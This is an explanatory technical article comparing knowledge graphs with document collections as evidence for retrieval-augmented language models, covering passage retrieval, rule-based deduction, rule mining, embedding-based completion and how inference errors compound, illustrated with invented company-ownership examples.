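# Knowledge graphs and document collections as grounding for language models: what inferable structure gains and what it costs

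## Knowledge graphs, document collections and the claim for graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that records facts as named relations between entities such as people, companies or places. A document collection records facts in ordinary sentences. Developers use both for grounding, which means supplying a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with evidence from outside the model. Many researchers argue that graphs provide better evidence because they show explicitly how facts connect and let software infer further facts. The claim matters in practice because an organisation with a store of documents rarely has a graph of their contents and would have to build one.

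Without outside evidence, a language model answers from its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists four weaknesses of this approach: the model's knowledge is limited to its training data, it sometimes invents facts (hallucination), it knows little about specialised fields, and nobody can see where an answer came from. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) cites tests in which accuracy fell sharply on facts about entities that seldom appear in training text. Work at Google Research, cited in *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that teaching a model new facts through further training can produce new hallucinations. So developers usually leave the model unchanged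 and add evidence to its input along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### How passage retrieval works

The usual method for documents is passage retrieval, in which software first cuts them into short passages. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses passages of at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 64 so that a fact on a boundary appears whole in one of them. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and a similarity search ranks the passages by their closeness to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding $q$ and the passage's embedding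 $p$, $q \cdot p / (|q||p|)$. The top few passages go to the language model.

Take two passages about invented companies:

> Harbour Foods bought 60 percent of Lind Dairy in 2021.
>
> Lind Dairy owns all of Fjord Cheese.

Suppose someone asks which company is ultimately behind Fjord Cheese. The sentence about Fjord Cheese will rank high because it contains the name. The sentence about the purchase never mentions Fjord Cheese, so in a large collection full of stories about cheese makers it may not reach the top five. *Walk&Retrieve* (Böckling, Paulheim and Iana) describes this as a general weakness of similarity search, which "fails to capture the relational knowledge" that connects passages far from the question in meaning. A question that requires joining two or more facts is called a multi-hop question, where a hop is one step along a relation.

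### Triples, ontologies and the public graphs

A graph holds the same content as triples, facts of the form subject, relation, object:

> (Harbour Foods, controls, Lind Dairy)
>
> (Lind Dairy, controls, Fjord Cheese)

In this example, one company controls another when it holds more than half of the shares, directly or through companies that it controls. Böckling and colleagues define a graph as $G = (V, E, R)$, where $V$ is the set of entities, $R$ the set of relation types, and $E \subseteq V \times R \times V$ the set of triples. The example has three entities, one relation type and two triples. A program that starts at Fjord Cheese reaches Harbour Foods in two hops, without relying on similarity of wording.

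Some graphs also come with an ontology, a set of formal definitions and rules for the classes and relations in the graph. An ontology for the example might include the rules that only companies can control companies, and that if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. From the second rule and the two triples, software can derive (Harbour Foods, controls, Fjord Cheese), which appears in neither passage. Such a conclusion is called a derived fact. Applying a rule like this is one of several kinds of inference that graphs allow.

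The triples omit the size of each holding and the year 2021, both of which were in the sentences. Sometimes this does no harm. Suppose a later document reports that Harbour Foods sold half of its stake in 2025. Half of any stake is at most 50 percent, so control has ended and an editor can safely delete the triple. If Harbour Foods had sold only a quarter, it would have kept 45 percent and lost control, but an owner that started with 80 percent and sold a quarter would have kept 60 percent and stayed in control. The triple is identical in both cases, so an editor would need the size of the original holding to know whether to delete it.

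The best-known public knowledge graphs cover general knowledge. Freebase and DBpedia both date from 2007. DBpedia draws its facts from Wikipedia, while Freebase drew on Wikipedia and other public datasets. In 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation had launched in 2012. Volunteers and import programs add Wikidata's entries, which numbered more than 123 million in October 2026.

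These are curated graphs: people wrote or checked the facts, or software converted them from records that already had a structure. Extracted graphs are built from running text, now usually by a language model that reads the documents and writes down triples. Much of the good reputation of graphs rests on curated ones. Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) write in *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* that curated, structured knowledge "aligns more closely with factual accuracy". Pan and colleagues mention a public graph, YAGO, whose makers put its accuracy above 95 percent, and note that Google kept a semi-automatically built graph out of production, partly because it missed a target of 99 percent. Extracted graphs are not necessarily as accurate as curated ones.

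Graph retrieval uses a graph to select evidence for a language model. Typically, software finds the entities mentioned in the question, picks out triples, paths or larger pieces of the graph around them, and writes these out as text for the model. As a middle way between graph and document retrieval, *SHREK* (2026) uses the graph only to locate passages, and the model reads five of them in their original wording.

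### The argument for graphs

Papers that favour graphs tend to combine several claims. Separating these claims is useful because each leads to a different prediction, and some could be true while others are false.

The most general claim for graphs is that they make relations explicit. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RAS*, a system that turns retrieved text into a small graph for each question, attribute much hallucination to passages that "lack explicit logical connections needed for precise reasoning". *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026) similarly objects that most systems treat evidence as "an unordered set of contexts". If missing connections are the problem, a model should answer more accurately from triples than from passages that hold the same facts, and its lead should widen as questions need more hops. The hard part of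 testing this is giving both inputs the same facts. If only one input contains the answer, the experiment measures coverage rather than form.

Graphs also identify their entities. Wikidata has separate identifiers for two entries labelled "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album. Text has no such identifiers, and writers call one company by many names; Zhang and colleagues credit graphs with resolving "varying terminologies for the same entities or relations". The advantage should therefore be largest in collections full of namesakes and abbreviations, and small where every name is unique. Curated graphs already have their entities identified, but in an extracted graph software has to merge the different mentions of each entity. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that without this step the graph fragments into near-duplicates. If "Lind Dairy"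 and "Lind" end up as two entities, the path from Fjord Cheese to Harbour Foods is broken. Measuring how much accuracy drops without the merging step would show how much of the benefit comes from it.

Graphs are also said to be shorter than text. *All Relations Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a graph as "a compact representation of the underlying text", and *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) faults text retrieval for bringing in redundant context. Zhang and colleagues put the saving at 26 to 97 percent of tokens, a range too wide to be informative, and give no reference for it. They also argue that language models accept only 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of input. Some commercial models already accepted far more at the time, so the stronger reasons for brevity now are price and distraction by irrelevant text. If brevity helps, triples should give more correct answers than passages at an equal number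 of tokens. Triples save tokens when they replace long passages in which one sentence matters, but two triples about Harbour Foods are hardly shorter than the two sentences.

The case for graphs rests mainly on the premise that facts in a graph can combine. *CARA* (2026) says that graphs let models reach evidence "distributed across multiple connected pieces of information"; *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) says that they allow "symbolic reasoning and accurate answers". The first claim concerns chaining, which means following stated triples from one to the next. If graphs help with chaining, their lead should grow with the number of hops. The second concerns inference, which means supplying a fact that nobody stated. An experimenter can test for inference by deleting a triple that answers a question directly, keeping the triples from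 which it follows, and asking again, since a system that now fails was only looking the fact up.

A model can also chain facts without a graph, by searching repeatedly. After reading that Lind Dairy owns Fjord Cheese, it can search for Lind Dairy. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary passage retrieval with five graph methods, usually called GraphRAG, and let the model search in several rounds with each. Repeated searching substantially improved passage retrieval and narrowed the gap, though the graph methods stayed ahead on complex multi-hop questions. A single search is therefore too weak a baseline for judging graph methods.

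Böckling and colleagues used an even weaker baseline. They tested their method, which writes out paths through a graph as sentences, on MetaQA, a benchmark of over 400,000 questions of one to three hops. The method's answers named a correct entity in 68 percent of cases, against 25 percent for a baseline listed as text-based retrieval. That baseline consisted of five triples drawn at random from the facts one hop away from the entities in the question. It contained no passages and would seldom have held a complete two-hop chain, so the gap doesn't show how the method compares with retrieval from documents.

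Supporters of graphs also say that users can trace the answers. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) refers to "interpretable evidence chains", and the chain from Fjord Cheese through Lind Dairy to Harbour Foods is easy to inspect. However, the chain shows only what evidence the model received, not whether the answer is faithful, meaning that the evidence supports it and the answer depends on that evidence. Replacing Harbour Foods with another company in the triple should change a faithful answer. If the answer stays the same, it came from the model's parameters and not from the chain. Graphs also have less of an advantage over documents here than their supporters suggest, because a system can cite passages too, and Pan and colleagues note research on attributing answers to source paragraphs and sentences.

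The remaining premise is that an editor can change a single fact. According to Zhang and colleagues, new information can enter a graph "without requiring a complete reindexing of the entire knowledge base". That is true, but a passage index also accepts a new passage without recomputing the old ones. The two differ in how the 2025 sale affects them. The sentence about the 2021 purchase remains true after the sale, and a model that retrieves both reports can work out who controls Lind Dairy now, while a model that retrieves only the older one will probably get it wrong. The triple (Harbour Foods, controls, Lind Dairy) becomes false, and someone has to delete it. Until then, the outdated graph, in the words of *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, "grounds the model in stale facts as confidently as a current one". Deleting the triple should change every answer that depended on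 it, including the answer about Fjord Cheese, unless the software stored the derived fact separately and did not remove it.

### The argument for documents

Triples drop qualifications that text keeps. Wang (2025), in *PropRAG*, gives the example of a drug that shrank tumours only in patients under 50 with a particular mutation. The likely triple, (drug, reduced, tumor size), suggests that the drug works for everyone. In another of Wang's examples, a company sale with a seller, a subsidiary, a buyer, a price and a date takes one sentence to describe in text. A graph needs seven triples tied to an artificial entity that stands for the transaction. Huang and colleagues call the loss of such qualifications "context loss" and distinguish it from the failure to extract a fact at all.

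If the objection is right, passages should work better than triples on questions about dates, amounts and conditions. For example, a model given the two triples would likely say yes if asked whether Harbour Foods controlled Fjord Cheese in 2019, but the two passages show that the purchase came later.

How far this counts against graphs depends on what a graph may contain. Wikidata already lets editors attach qualifiers to a fact, such as the year to which a population figure applies, and "60 percent" and "2021" could be attached to a holding in the same way. If adding qualifiers closes the gap on dated questions, the gap came from using bare triples. A graph could also hold long text spans in place of entity names. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) observes that graphs can score well on retrieval tests for this reason, and it penalises them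 for it.

Wang's system stores short, self-contained sentences instead of triples and links those that share an entity. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four hops to answer, its first five results included 77.3 percent of the passages needed, more than earlier methods of its type achieved. So the case for linking facts does not depend on storing them as triples.

Lin and colleagues expect language models, which are "primarily trained on natural language patterns", to have trouble with structured data. Two relevant experiments seem at first to disagree.

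Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, gave ten models two contradictory pieces of evidence, one as plain text and the other as triples, a table or an infobox (the summary box of a Wikipedia article). They used only claims that the model had failed to produce unaided in 16 attempts, so that it could not answer from memory, and they shuffled the order of the evidence. When a model chose one side, it chose triples over text in about 34 percent of cases. It chose tables over text in 40 percent, and infoboxes less often than triples. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preference for text comes from the training data.

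In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), Dai, Hua and colleagues found that all five models they tested answered questions better from triples than from text, at every number of hops. People had written the documents, and annotators had listed the triples in them by hand. Each model answered questions from either the document or its triples in random order. GPT-4 got 59 percent of one-hop questions right from Wikipedia text and 75 percent from triples. On three-hop questions, it got 18 percent right from text and 25 percent from triples.

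The results are compatible, because one experiment measured which source a model follows when two conflict and the other measured how well it finds an answer when it has only one. Neither establishes the claim for graphs. Dai and colleagues generated their questions from the triples, so the triples were certain to contain the answer, and the model had no surrounding prose to search through. The triples' lead also did not widen steadily with the number of hops, as the premise about explicit relations implies it should. For GPT-4 it was 16 points at one hop, under 4 at two and under 8 at three. Liu and colleagues mostly tested small models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters. All the models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, so the preference for text or the benefit of triples may have shrunk in newer ones.

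Last, the documents already exist. Lin and colleagues call unstructured data the "most abundant and widely available form" of outside information. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* argues for using graphs but calls them "costly to build, specialized to a domain", and Jiang and colleagues consider building a single graph of a very large collection such as Wikipedia prohibitively expensive. A fact that nobody has added to the graph is missing from the evidence, even if a document states it plainly. This gap between a graph and the world is called incompleteness.

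A comparison should therefore draw its questions from the documents or from what users ask, regardless of what the graph contains, because questions written from the graph can't reveal facts it is missing. A second prediction is that a graph that costs $B$ to build and saves $s$ on each question recovers its cost after $B/s$ questions, or later if someone has to correct it in the meantime. If it saves nothing per question, only better answers can justify it. The objection is much weaker where the facts are already in structured records. For example, a share register lists who holds how much of Lind Dairy, and a short program can convert it into triples without reading any documents.

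## What can be inferred from a knowledge graph

Inferring new facts from a knowledge graph can mean any of three operations. Deduction applies rules that people have written. Rule mining searches the graph for regularities and turns them into rules. Knowledge graph completion trains a model to score how plausible a missing triple is. A deduced fact must be true if the triples and the rules are true, but mining and completion produce guesses, which are often wrong.

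### Deduction by rules

Written as logic, the control rule from the running example is

$$controls(x,y) \wedge controls(y,z) \Rightarrow controls(x,z)$$

The letters stand for any entity. The conditions to the left of the arrow form the rule's body, and the conclusion to the right is its head. To let the rule apply more than once, suppose that another invented company, Nordhavn Group, controls Harbour Foods. The graph then states three triples:

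> (Nordhavn Group, controls, Harbour Foods)
>
> (Harbour Foods, controls, Lind Dairy)
>
> (Lind Dairy, controls, Fjord Cheese)

In forward chaining, a program called a rule engine applies every rule to every set of facts that matches its body, adds the conclusions to the graph, and repeats until a round adds nothing. In the first round it joins neighbouring triples and adds (Nordhavn Group, controls, Lind Dairy) and (Harbour Foods, controls, Fjord Cheese). In the second round it uses those new facts to add (Nordhavn Group, controls, Fjord Cheese). The third round produces no new facts, so the engine stops with six triples, three stated and three derived.

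The process always ends, because $n$ entities and $r$ relation types allow at most $r n^2$ triples, and every round except the last adds at least one. A rule with $v$ variables can match in at most $n^v$ ways per round, so for a fixed set of rules the total computation grows as a polynomial in the size of the graph. The exponent increases with the number of variables, however, so rules with many variables can require a great deal of computation. Rules of this kind make up Datalog, a language that dates from 1977.

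An engine is sound if every fact it derives follows from the triples and rules, and complete if it derives every fact that follows. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines "follows" in terms of models. A model of a graph is any state of affairs in which all its triples and rules hold, and one graph entails another if every model of the first is also a model of the second. Nordhavn Group controls Fjord Cheese in every state of affairs where the three triples and the control rule hold, so the graph entails that fact. Forward chaining is both sound and complete for Datalog.

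These guarantees are relative to the rules, and the rules may leave something out. Suppose that Harbour Foods also controls Olsen Creamery, and that Lind Dairy and Olsen Creamery each hold 30 percent of Skagen Butter. Harbour Foods then controls Skagen Butter, because companies that it controls hold 60 percent between them. The chain rule can't derive this, since neither shareholder controls Skagen Butter alone. Bellomarini, Sallinger and Gottlob (2018), in *The Vadalog System*, capture such cases with two rules:

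$$own(x,y,w),\; w > 0.5 \Rightarrow controls(x,y)$$

$$controls(x,y),\; own(y,z,w),\; \textstyle\sum_y w > 0.5 \Rightarrow controls(x,z)$$

Here $w$ is the fraction of shares, and the sum runs over all the companies $y$ that $x$ controls. The fuller rules need an operator for sums, which standard Datalog lacks. They also need the size of each holding, which the bare triples omit, so some inferences can't be drawn from a graph without amounts.

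### Richer languages and their cost

Reasoning generally gets harder as a rule language can express more. RDF Schema (RDFS) can express hierarchies of classes and relations, and the types of entity that a relation connects. OWL 2, the second version of the Web Ontology Language, adds many more features and has restricted versions, called profiles, for particular uses.

| Language | Something it can state | Effect on reasoning |
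|---|---|---|
| RDFS | Every dairy is a company | A few simple rules suffice |
| Datalog | Control passes down a chain of any length | Always ends, in polynomial time for fixed rules |
| OWL 2 RL | "Lind" and "Lind Dairy" are the same company | Works by rules, which miss some conclusions about existence, negation and counting |
| OWL 2 QL | Every company has some key person | Software can rewrite the question and leave the graph as it is |
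| OWL 2 DL | Every company is either public or private | An answer always exists in principle, but finding it may take too long on large graphs |

RDFS, the simplest of these languages, uses statements about a relation's subject to derive types, which can surprise people who expect it to check data. If an ontology defines the subject of "controls" as a company, and someone enters the triple (Anna Lind, controls, Lind Dairy), the engine infers that Anna Lind is a company and raises no error. Catching the mistake requires a further statement that no person is a company.

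Reasoning with either-or statements takes a lot of computation because the engine may have to consider each possibility. If every company is either public or private, there are $2^{20}$ possible combinations for 20 companies of unknown status, which is more than a million. According to the survey, people don't typically apply such reasoning to large-scale data, though it can be useful for modelling a complex field such as medicine.

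Rules that assert existence cause a different problem. An engine applying the rule that every company has some key person has to invent a placeholder for that person. With a further rule that every person has a parent, who is also a person, each placeholder would need another and forward chaining would never stop. The limit of $r n^2$ triples no longer helps, because $n$ keeps growing. Bellomarini and colleagues note that reasoning with Datalog plus such rules is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always finish and give the right answer in every case. Their system restricts how placeholders may pass from rule to rule, which keeps reasoning polynomial in the size of the data while still allowing it to follow chains of any length.

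Full OWL is undecidable too. The survey describes three ways to handle this: use an engine that always finishes but misses some conclusions, restrict the language, or accept an engine that may run forever. Missing a few conclusions is often tolerable when the graph is incomplete anyway, though it might matter much more in medicine.

The resources that inference needs also depend on how many facts the rules produce. A chain of $n$ companies has $n-1$ stated control triples and $n(n-1)/2$ triples after forward chaining, so a chain of 1,000 companies goes from 999 triples to 499,500. Real ownership chains are much shorter, but similar growth occurs in other data. Pinheiro (2026), in *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt*, ran rules over three artificial graphs. On a standard test graph of universities, 99 rules increased the number of facts by 38 percent, from 336,130 to 462,719. On a small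 network of accounts that follow one another, three rules increased it from 921 to 21,458. A larger network of the same type had about 92,000 stated facts and 18.3 million pairs of accounts connected by some path.

Materialisation is the database term for storing every derived fact in advance. It makes questions quick to answer because the engine doesn't have to apply the rules again. *Optimised Storage for Datalog Reasoning* (2023) describes this as trading preprocessing time and storage for speed, and presents special storage methods for chain rules like the control rule. The alternative is to derive facts only when they are needed to answer a question. For the question "Which dairies does Nordhavn Group control?", software could replace "dairies" with a list of all the subclasses of dairy and search the original graph. This works for class hierarchies, but no fixed list of joins covers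 a control chain of unknown length, so the engine has to apply the rule repeatedly when answering the question.

### What a missing triple means

Before the Nordhavn Group triple was added, the graph recorded no controller for Harbour Foods. Software that made the closed-world assumption, treating missing triples as false, would have wrongly reported that Harbour Foods was independent. Under the open-world assumption, which OWL adopts, a missing triple is unknown. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, consider the open-world assumption justified because graphs are so incomplete. In Freebase, for example, 71 percent of people had no recorded place of birth, although the schema made that field mandatory.

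The assumption that the graph may be missing facts makes no difference to a question such as "Does Harbour Foods control Fjord Cheese?" when the engine can derive a yes. It matters a lot for questions involving "none", "all" or "how many". An empty search result doesn't establish that no company controls Nordhavn Group. The graph can refute "all Harbour Foods subsidiaries are dairies" but can't confirm it. Even if every subsidiary in the graph makes dairy products, a missing one may run trucks. A count of two subsidiaries supports no stronger answer than "at least two".

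Even a count of "at least two" requires assuming that different names refer to different things, which OWL does not assume. The names "Lind" and "Lind Dairy" may refer to one company unless the ontology implies otherwise. A count over an extracted graph with many duplicates can therefore be too high as well as too low.

A graph can sometimes support a definite no. If Harbour Foods holds 60 percent of Lind Dairy, no other company can hold more than 40 percent, so none directly holds a majority. This deduction needs the share size, which bare triples omit. Software can also treat part of a graph as complete. If the graph came from a share register that lists every holder, an absent holding is zero. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) predicts where a graph is complete, using rules mined from examples that people have judged complete or incomplete, but these predictions can be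 wrong.

Documents have the same problem, since a collection that never mentions an owner does not show that there is none. But a sentence can state a total or an absence, such as "Harbour Foods has four subsidiaries" or "no shareholder has control". A graph could also hold such statements, and OWL can express negative facts, but Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek (2020) observe in *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3* that the large graphs do not store them. For questions about totals or absences, a passage that states the answer is better evidence than a count of triples.

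Some rule languages let rules treat facts missing from the graph as false, which is the closed-world assumption. For example, a rule might classify a company as independent if the graph contains no controlling owner. If the company has an owner that the graph omits, the engine will derive a false fact even though it applies the rule correctly. Deduction's guarantee holds only for conclusions drawn from facts in the graph, so it doesn't cover rules with "no" or "not" in their conditions, which depend on facts being absent.

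### Rules mined from data

People write the rules in an ontology from what they know, or decide, the terms mean, while mined rules come from counting. In the survey's example, if 187 of 195 capital cities have an international airport, software can predict with a confidence of 0.959 that another capital has one. The prediction fails for Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein.

AMIE is the best-known family of programs for mining rules from large graphs. It starts with rules that have no conditions and adds one condition at a time. Adding a condition can never increase the number of facts a rule correctly predicts, so AMIE can abandon a branch of the search once that number gets too small. AMIE 3, by Lajus and colleagues, searches very large graphs in minutes and by default keeps rules with at most two conditions.

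For a rule with body $B$ and head $r(s,o)$, AMIE's support is the number of predicted pairs that the graph already contains:

$$supp = |\{(s,o) : B \wedge r(s,o)\}|$$

Head coverage divides support by the number of triples with relation $r$, so it measures how much of that relation the rule accounts for. Confidence divides support by a count of the rule's predictions, and there are two ways to count them:

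$$conf = \frac{supp}{|\{(s,o) : B\}|} \qquad conf_{PCA} = \frac{supp}{|\{(s,o) : \exists o' \; B \wedge r(s,o')\}|}$$

Standard confidence counts every prediction and treats those absent from the graph as errors. The other version relies on the partial completeness assumption (PCA): if the graph gives any value of $r$ for a subject, it gives all of them. A prediction counts as an error only if the graph has some other value for that subject. Where the graph has no value at all, the measure ignores the prediction. (For relations in which each object has few subjects, AMIE applies the assumption the other way round.)

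Take the rule that a company has its head office in the same city as the company that controls it:

$$controls(x,y) \wedge basedIn(x,z) \Rightarrow basedIn(y,z)$$

Suppose the graph contains five control triples, in which Nordhavn Group controls Harbour Foods, Harbour Foods controls Lind Dairy, Olsen Creamery and Skagen Butter, and Lind Dairy controls Fjord Cheese. It also places Nordhavn Group, Harbour Foods and Lind Dairy in Bergen, and Olsen Creamery in Oslo. The rule makes five predictions.

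| Predicted location | Location in the graph | Standard confidence | PCA confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Foods, Bergen | Bergen | correct | correct |
| Lind Dairy, Bergen | Bergen | correct | correct |
| Olsen Creamery, Bergen | Oslo | error | error |
| Skagen Butter, Bergen | none | error | ignored |
| Fjord Cheese, Bergen | none | error | ignored |

Support is 2. Head coverage is 2/4, or 0.5, because the graph has four locations and the rule predicts two of them. Standard confidence is 2/5, or 0.4, and PCA confidence is 2/3, or about 0.67.

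The error in each measure depends on the missing locations. If Skagen Butter and Fjord Cheese are both in Bergen, the rule is right four times out of five and both measures are too low, standard confidence by much more. If both companies are somewhere else, the rule is right two times out of five, and PCA confidence is too high. Confidence can also change when only the graph has changed. Deleting the location of Lind Dairy leaves one correct prediction unconfirmed and removes the prediction about Fjord Cheese, which depended on that location. Standard confidence then falls to 1/4 and PCA confidence to 1/2.

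Standard confidence and PCA confidence can differ widely in practice. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics published rules that AMIE mined from a sample of about 47,000 facts in the public graph YAGO2. One rule is that people who were born and died in the same place lived there. Its standard confidence is 4.62 percent, because the sample gives few people's places of residence, but its PCA confidence is 100 percent. Another rule, that people created whatever they are known for, has a standard confidence of 3.01 percent and a PCA confidence of 100 percent, though it is clearly not true in general. The mining run kept rules with as few as two correct predictions, so a PCA confidence of 100 percent may rest on very little evidence.

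*Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) reports that PCA confidence was better than standard confidence at ranking the rules with good new predictions first. But only 30 to 40 percent of the new facts that AMIE's rules predicted on YAGO2 were correct. The partial completeness assumption behind PCA confidence also fails for relations with many values. Nickel and colleagues mention films for which a graph lists only the main actors. PCA confidence would count a correct prediction about a minor actor in such a film as an error.

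A rule-mining program has to assume something about the facts missing from a knowledge graph. If it treated them all as unknown, Lajus and colleagues point out, nothing would count against a rule, and the program could report that all people play the violin as long as the graph contained enough violinists. The reliability of its confidence scores therefore depends on how accurate its assumption is.

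A rule engine runs a mined rule exactly as it runs a rule from an ontology. If an editor loads the head-office rule, the engine derives that Skagen Butter is in Bergen, and the new triple looks no different from one that follows from a definition. Lajus and colleagues suggest more careful uses, such as proposing facts to fill gaps or flagging possible mistakes when a stated fact conflicts with a strong rule.

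### Completion by embeddings

The embeddings in the previous section represented passages. Embeddings of a graph represent its entities and relations, again as lists of numbers, and software adjusts them until the numbers reproduce the graph's triples as well as possible. A simple and influential method is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced. It gives each entity a point and each relation a direction, and aims for $h + r \approx t$ whenever the triple (head $h$, relation $r$, tail $t$) is in the graph. The score of a triple is the distance

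$$d(h + r, t) = \lVert h + r - t \rVert$$

and a lower score makes the triple more plausible. To train the model, software takes a true triple and makes a corrupted copy by replacing its head or tail with a random entity. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce

$$\left[\gamma + d(h+r,t) - d(h'+r,t')\right]_+$$

where $h'$ and $t'$ belong to the corrupted copy and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The loss reaches zero once the true triple scores better than the copy by at least the margin $\gamma$.

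This two-dimensional example ignores TransE's requirement that every entity's vector have length 1. If Harbour Foods is at (1, 3) and "controls" is the step (0, −1), then under the model the companies it controls should be near (1, 2). Lind Dairy at (1.1, 2), Olsen Creamery at (1, 1.7) and Fjord Cheese at (1.1, 1) are 0.1, 0.3 and about 1.0 away from that point, so the model ranks them in that order.

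By the control rule, Harbour Foods controls Fjord Cheese. TransE scores the stated triple (Lind Dairy, controls, Fjord Cheese) perfectly, since one step from (1.1, 2) leads to (1.1, 1), but it can't fit both the stated triples and the derived one exactly unless the step is zero. Let $h$, $l$ and $f$ be the points for Harbour Foods, Lind Dairy and Fjord Cheese, and let $r$ be the step for "controls". If $h + r = l$, $l + r = f$ and $h + r = f$, then $l = f$, so $r = 0$ and all three companies sit at the same point. The model would then also give a perfect score to the false triple (Fjord Cheese, controls, Harbour Foods). Bordes and colleagues chose a step because parent-child relations are so common in graphs. A step suits those relations well, but it doesn't suit ancestor relations, which are transitive.

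Other scoring functions avoid this defect, but they still only rank candidates, so a completion model asked which company controls Nordhavn Group will put some company first even if the true owner is a family. The score comes with no chain of premises that a reader could check. Some models convert scores into probabilities, which makes the uncertainty easier to use, but a probability of 0.95 does not prove that a fact is true.

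These models are usually tested on how well they rank candidates. Bordes and colleagues removed the head or tail from each test triple, scored every entity in the graph as a replacement, and counted how often the correct one ranked in the top ten. They used a sample of Freebase with 14,951 entities and excluded other known true answers from the ranking so that these wouldn't displace the correct one. TransE succeeded in 47.1 percent of cases, compared with 44.1 percent for the best earlier method they tested. The result is old, but even a newer model with a higher score could return up to nine wrong candidates alongside the right one.

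Missing facts also cause problems here, because a random replacement sometimes produces a triple that is true but absent from the graph. Training then pushes the model away from a fact it should predict. Removing known true triples from the test still leaves in any true triples that nobody has entered.

Such scores are well suited to filtering claims that software extracts from web pages, a use Nickel and colleagues describe. If the software extracts the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, a model can score the claim as unlikely based on related facts in the graph, such as his having been US president. The score is then one piece of evidence about a claim that already has a source.

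### How errors compound

A sound engine never derives a false conclusion from true premises, but it does not protect against false premises. The conclusion that Nordhavn Group controls Fjord Cheese depends on three stated triples. If each triple is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all three are right with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. With ten triples, the probability drops to about 0.35.

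More accurate graphs stay reliable over much longer chains of inference. Nickel and colleagues cite an accuracy of 99 percent for Freebase. At that accuracy, three premises are all correct with probability 0.97, and ten with probability 0.90. A few points of accuracy that make little difference when looking up single facts can therefore make a large difference for chains.

The probability that all three premises are correct, 0.73, is not quite the probability that the conclusion is true, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, Nordhavn Group might control Fjord Cheese through some other subsidiary. If two derivations of one fact share no triples and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has three correct premises is $1 - (1 - 0.729)^2$, or about 0.93.

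Errors are often not independent, because a program that confuses two companies once may do so throughout the graph. If three triples are each right with probability 0.9, the chance that all are right is between 0.7 and 0.9, however the errors are related. It is 0.7 if no two errors ever occur together, and 0.9 if all three always occur together.

A false triple also causes more errors in a graph with rules. After forward chaining, the chain of four companies has six facts. Four of them are the middle triple, between Harbour Foods and Lind Dairy, and the three facts derived from it. After the 2025 sale, all four are wrong unless some other holding still gives Harbour Foods control.

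### Who performs the inference

In many systems that use graph retrieval, no inference engine runs when a user asks a question, and the language model just reads the selected triples. If the model answers that Nordhavn Group controls Fjord Cheese, it has joined the triples itself, by the same process it uses to answer from prose. Nothing guarantees that it will use every triple, stop at the right company or refrain from adding a connection from memory. The graph's formal semantics, which define entailment and completeness, play no part in producing the answer.

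The difference shows up as chains get longer. An engine applies the control rule as reliably in the tenth round as in the first, but GPT-4's accuracy on triples fell steeply between one hop and three in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Newer models should do much better, but they still can't guarantee a correct answer. A model can, however, notice that "sold half of its stake" matters although no rule mentions sales, and it can work with a sentence that nobody has converted into triples.

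A developer who wants the guarantee can have the engine derive the facts in advance, so that the model only has to read (Nordhavn Group, controls, Fjord Cheese) like any other triple. This works when the developer knows which rules users will need. When the rules come with the question, the model can translate them from ordinary language into a symbolic program for an external solver to execute, which *DeonticBench* (2026) describes as a common approach.

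Pinheiro tested the approach with Claude Haiku 5.5 on 23 questions about the three graphs, asking each question three times. In the first arrangement, the engine had already derived all the facts implied by the graph's rules, and the model wrote only what each question required beyond them. With thinking enabled, 66 of 69 answers were exactly right. In the second, the model also had to write the graph's rules from English descriptions, and 65 of 69 were right. Results were about the same for SQL, Python and the graph query language SPARQL, so the benefit is not particular to Datalog. The experiment didn't include a model that answered by reading the triples, so it can't show how much the engine improved accuracy.

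The engine guarantees that its conclusions follow from the rules, but someone still has to write the right rules. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 tasks that required writing a Datalog program from a question in plain language. Each program had to produce exactly the right output on data the model had not seen. The best result from a single prompt was 75.7 percent. Coding agents, which could run their programs on example data and revise them, reached up to 86.8 percent. The tasks are harder than Pinheiro's in at least one respect, since 78 of the 136 reference programs refer back to their own conclusions, as the control rule does, compared with three of Pinheiro's 23 questions.

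In Li and colleagues' results, most failures from a single prompt were programs that the engine rejected, often because the model had used a relation without declaring it. These failures are inconvenient, but the user can see them. The agents eliminated nearly all of them, and most of the remaining failures were programs that ran and gave wrong answers, mainly on tasks that involve chains. For example, if a model omits the condition that a holding must exceed half, the engine will derive that Harbour Foods controls every company in which Lind Dairy owns even a single share. Each step follows from the rule, and the answer looks as certain to the user as a correct one.

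## How a language model gets evidence out of an existing graph

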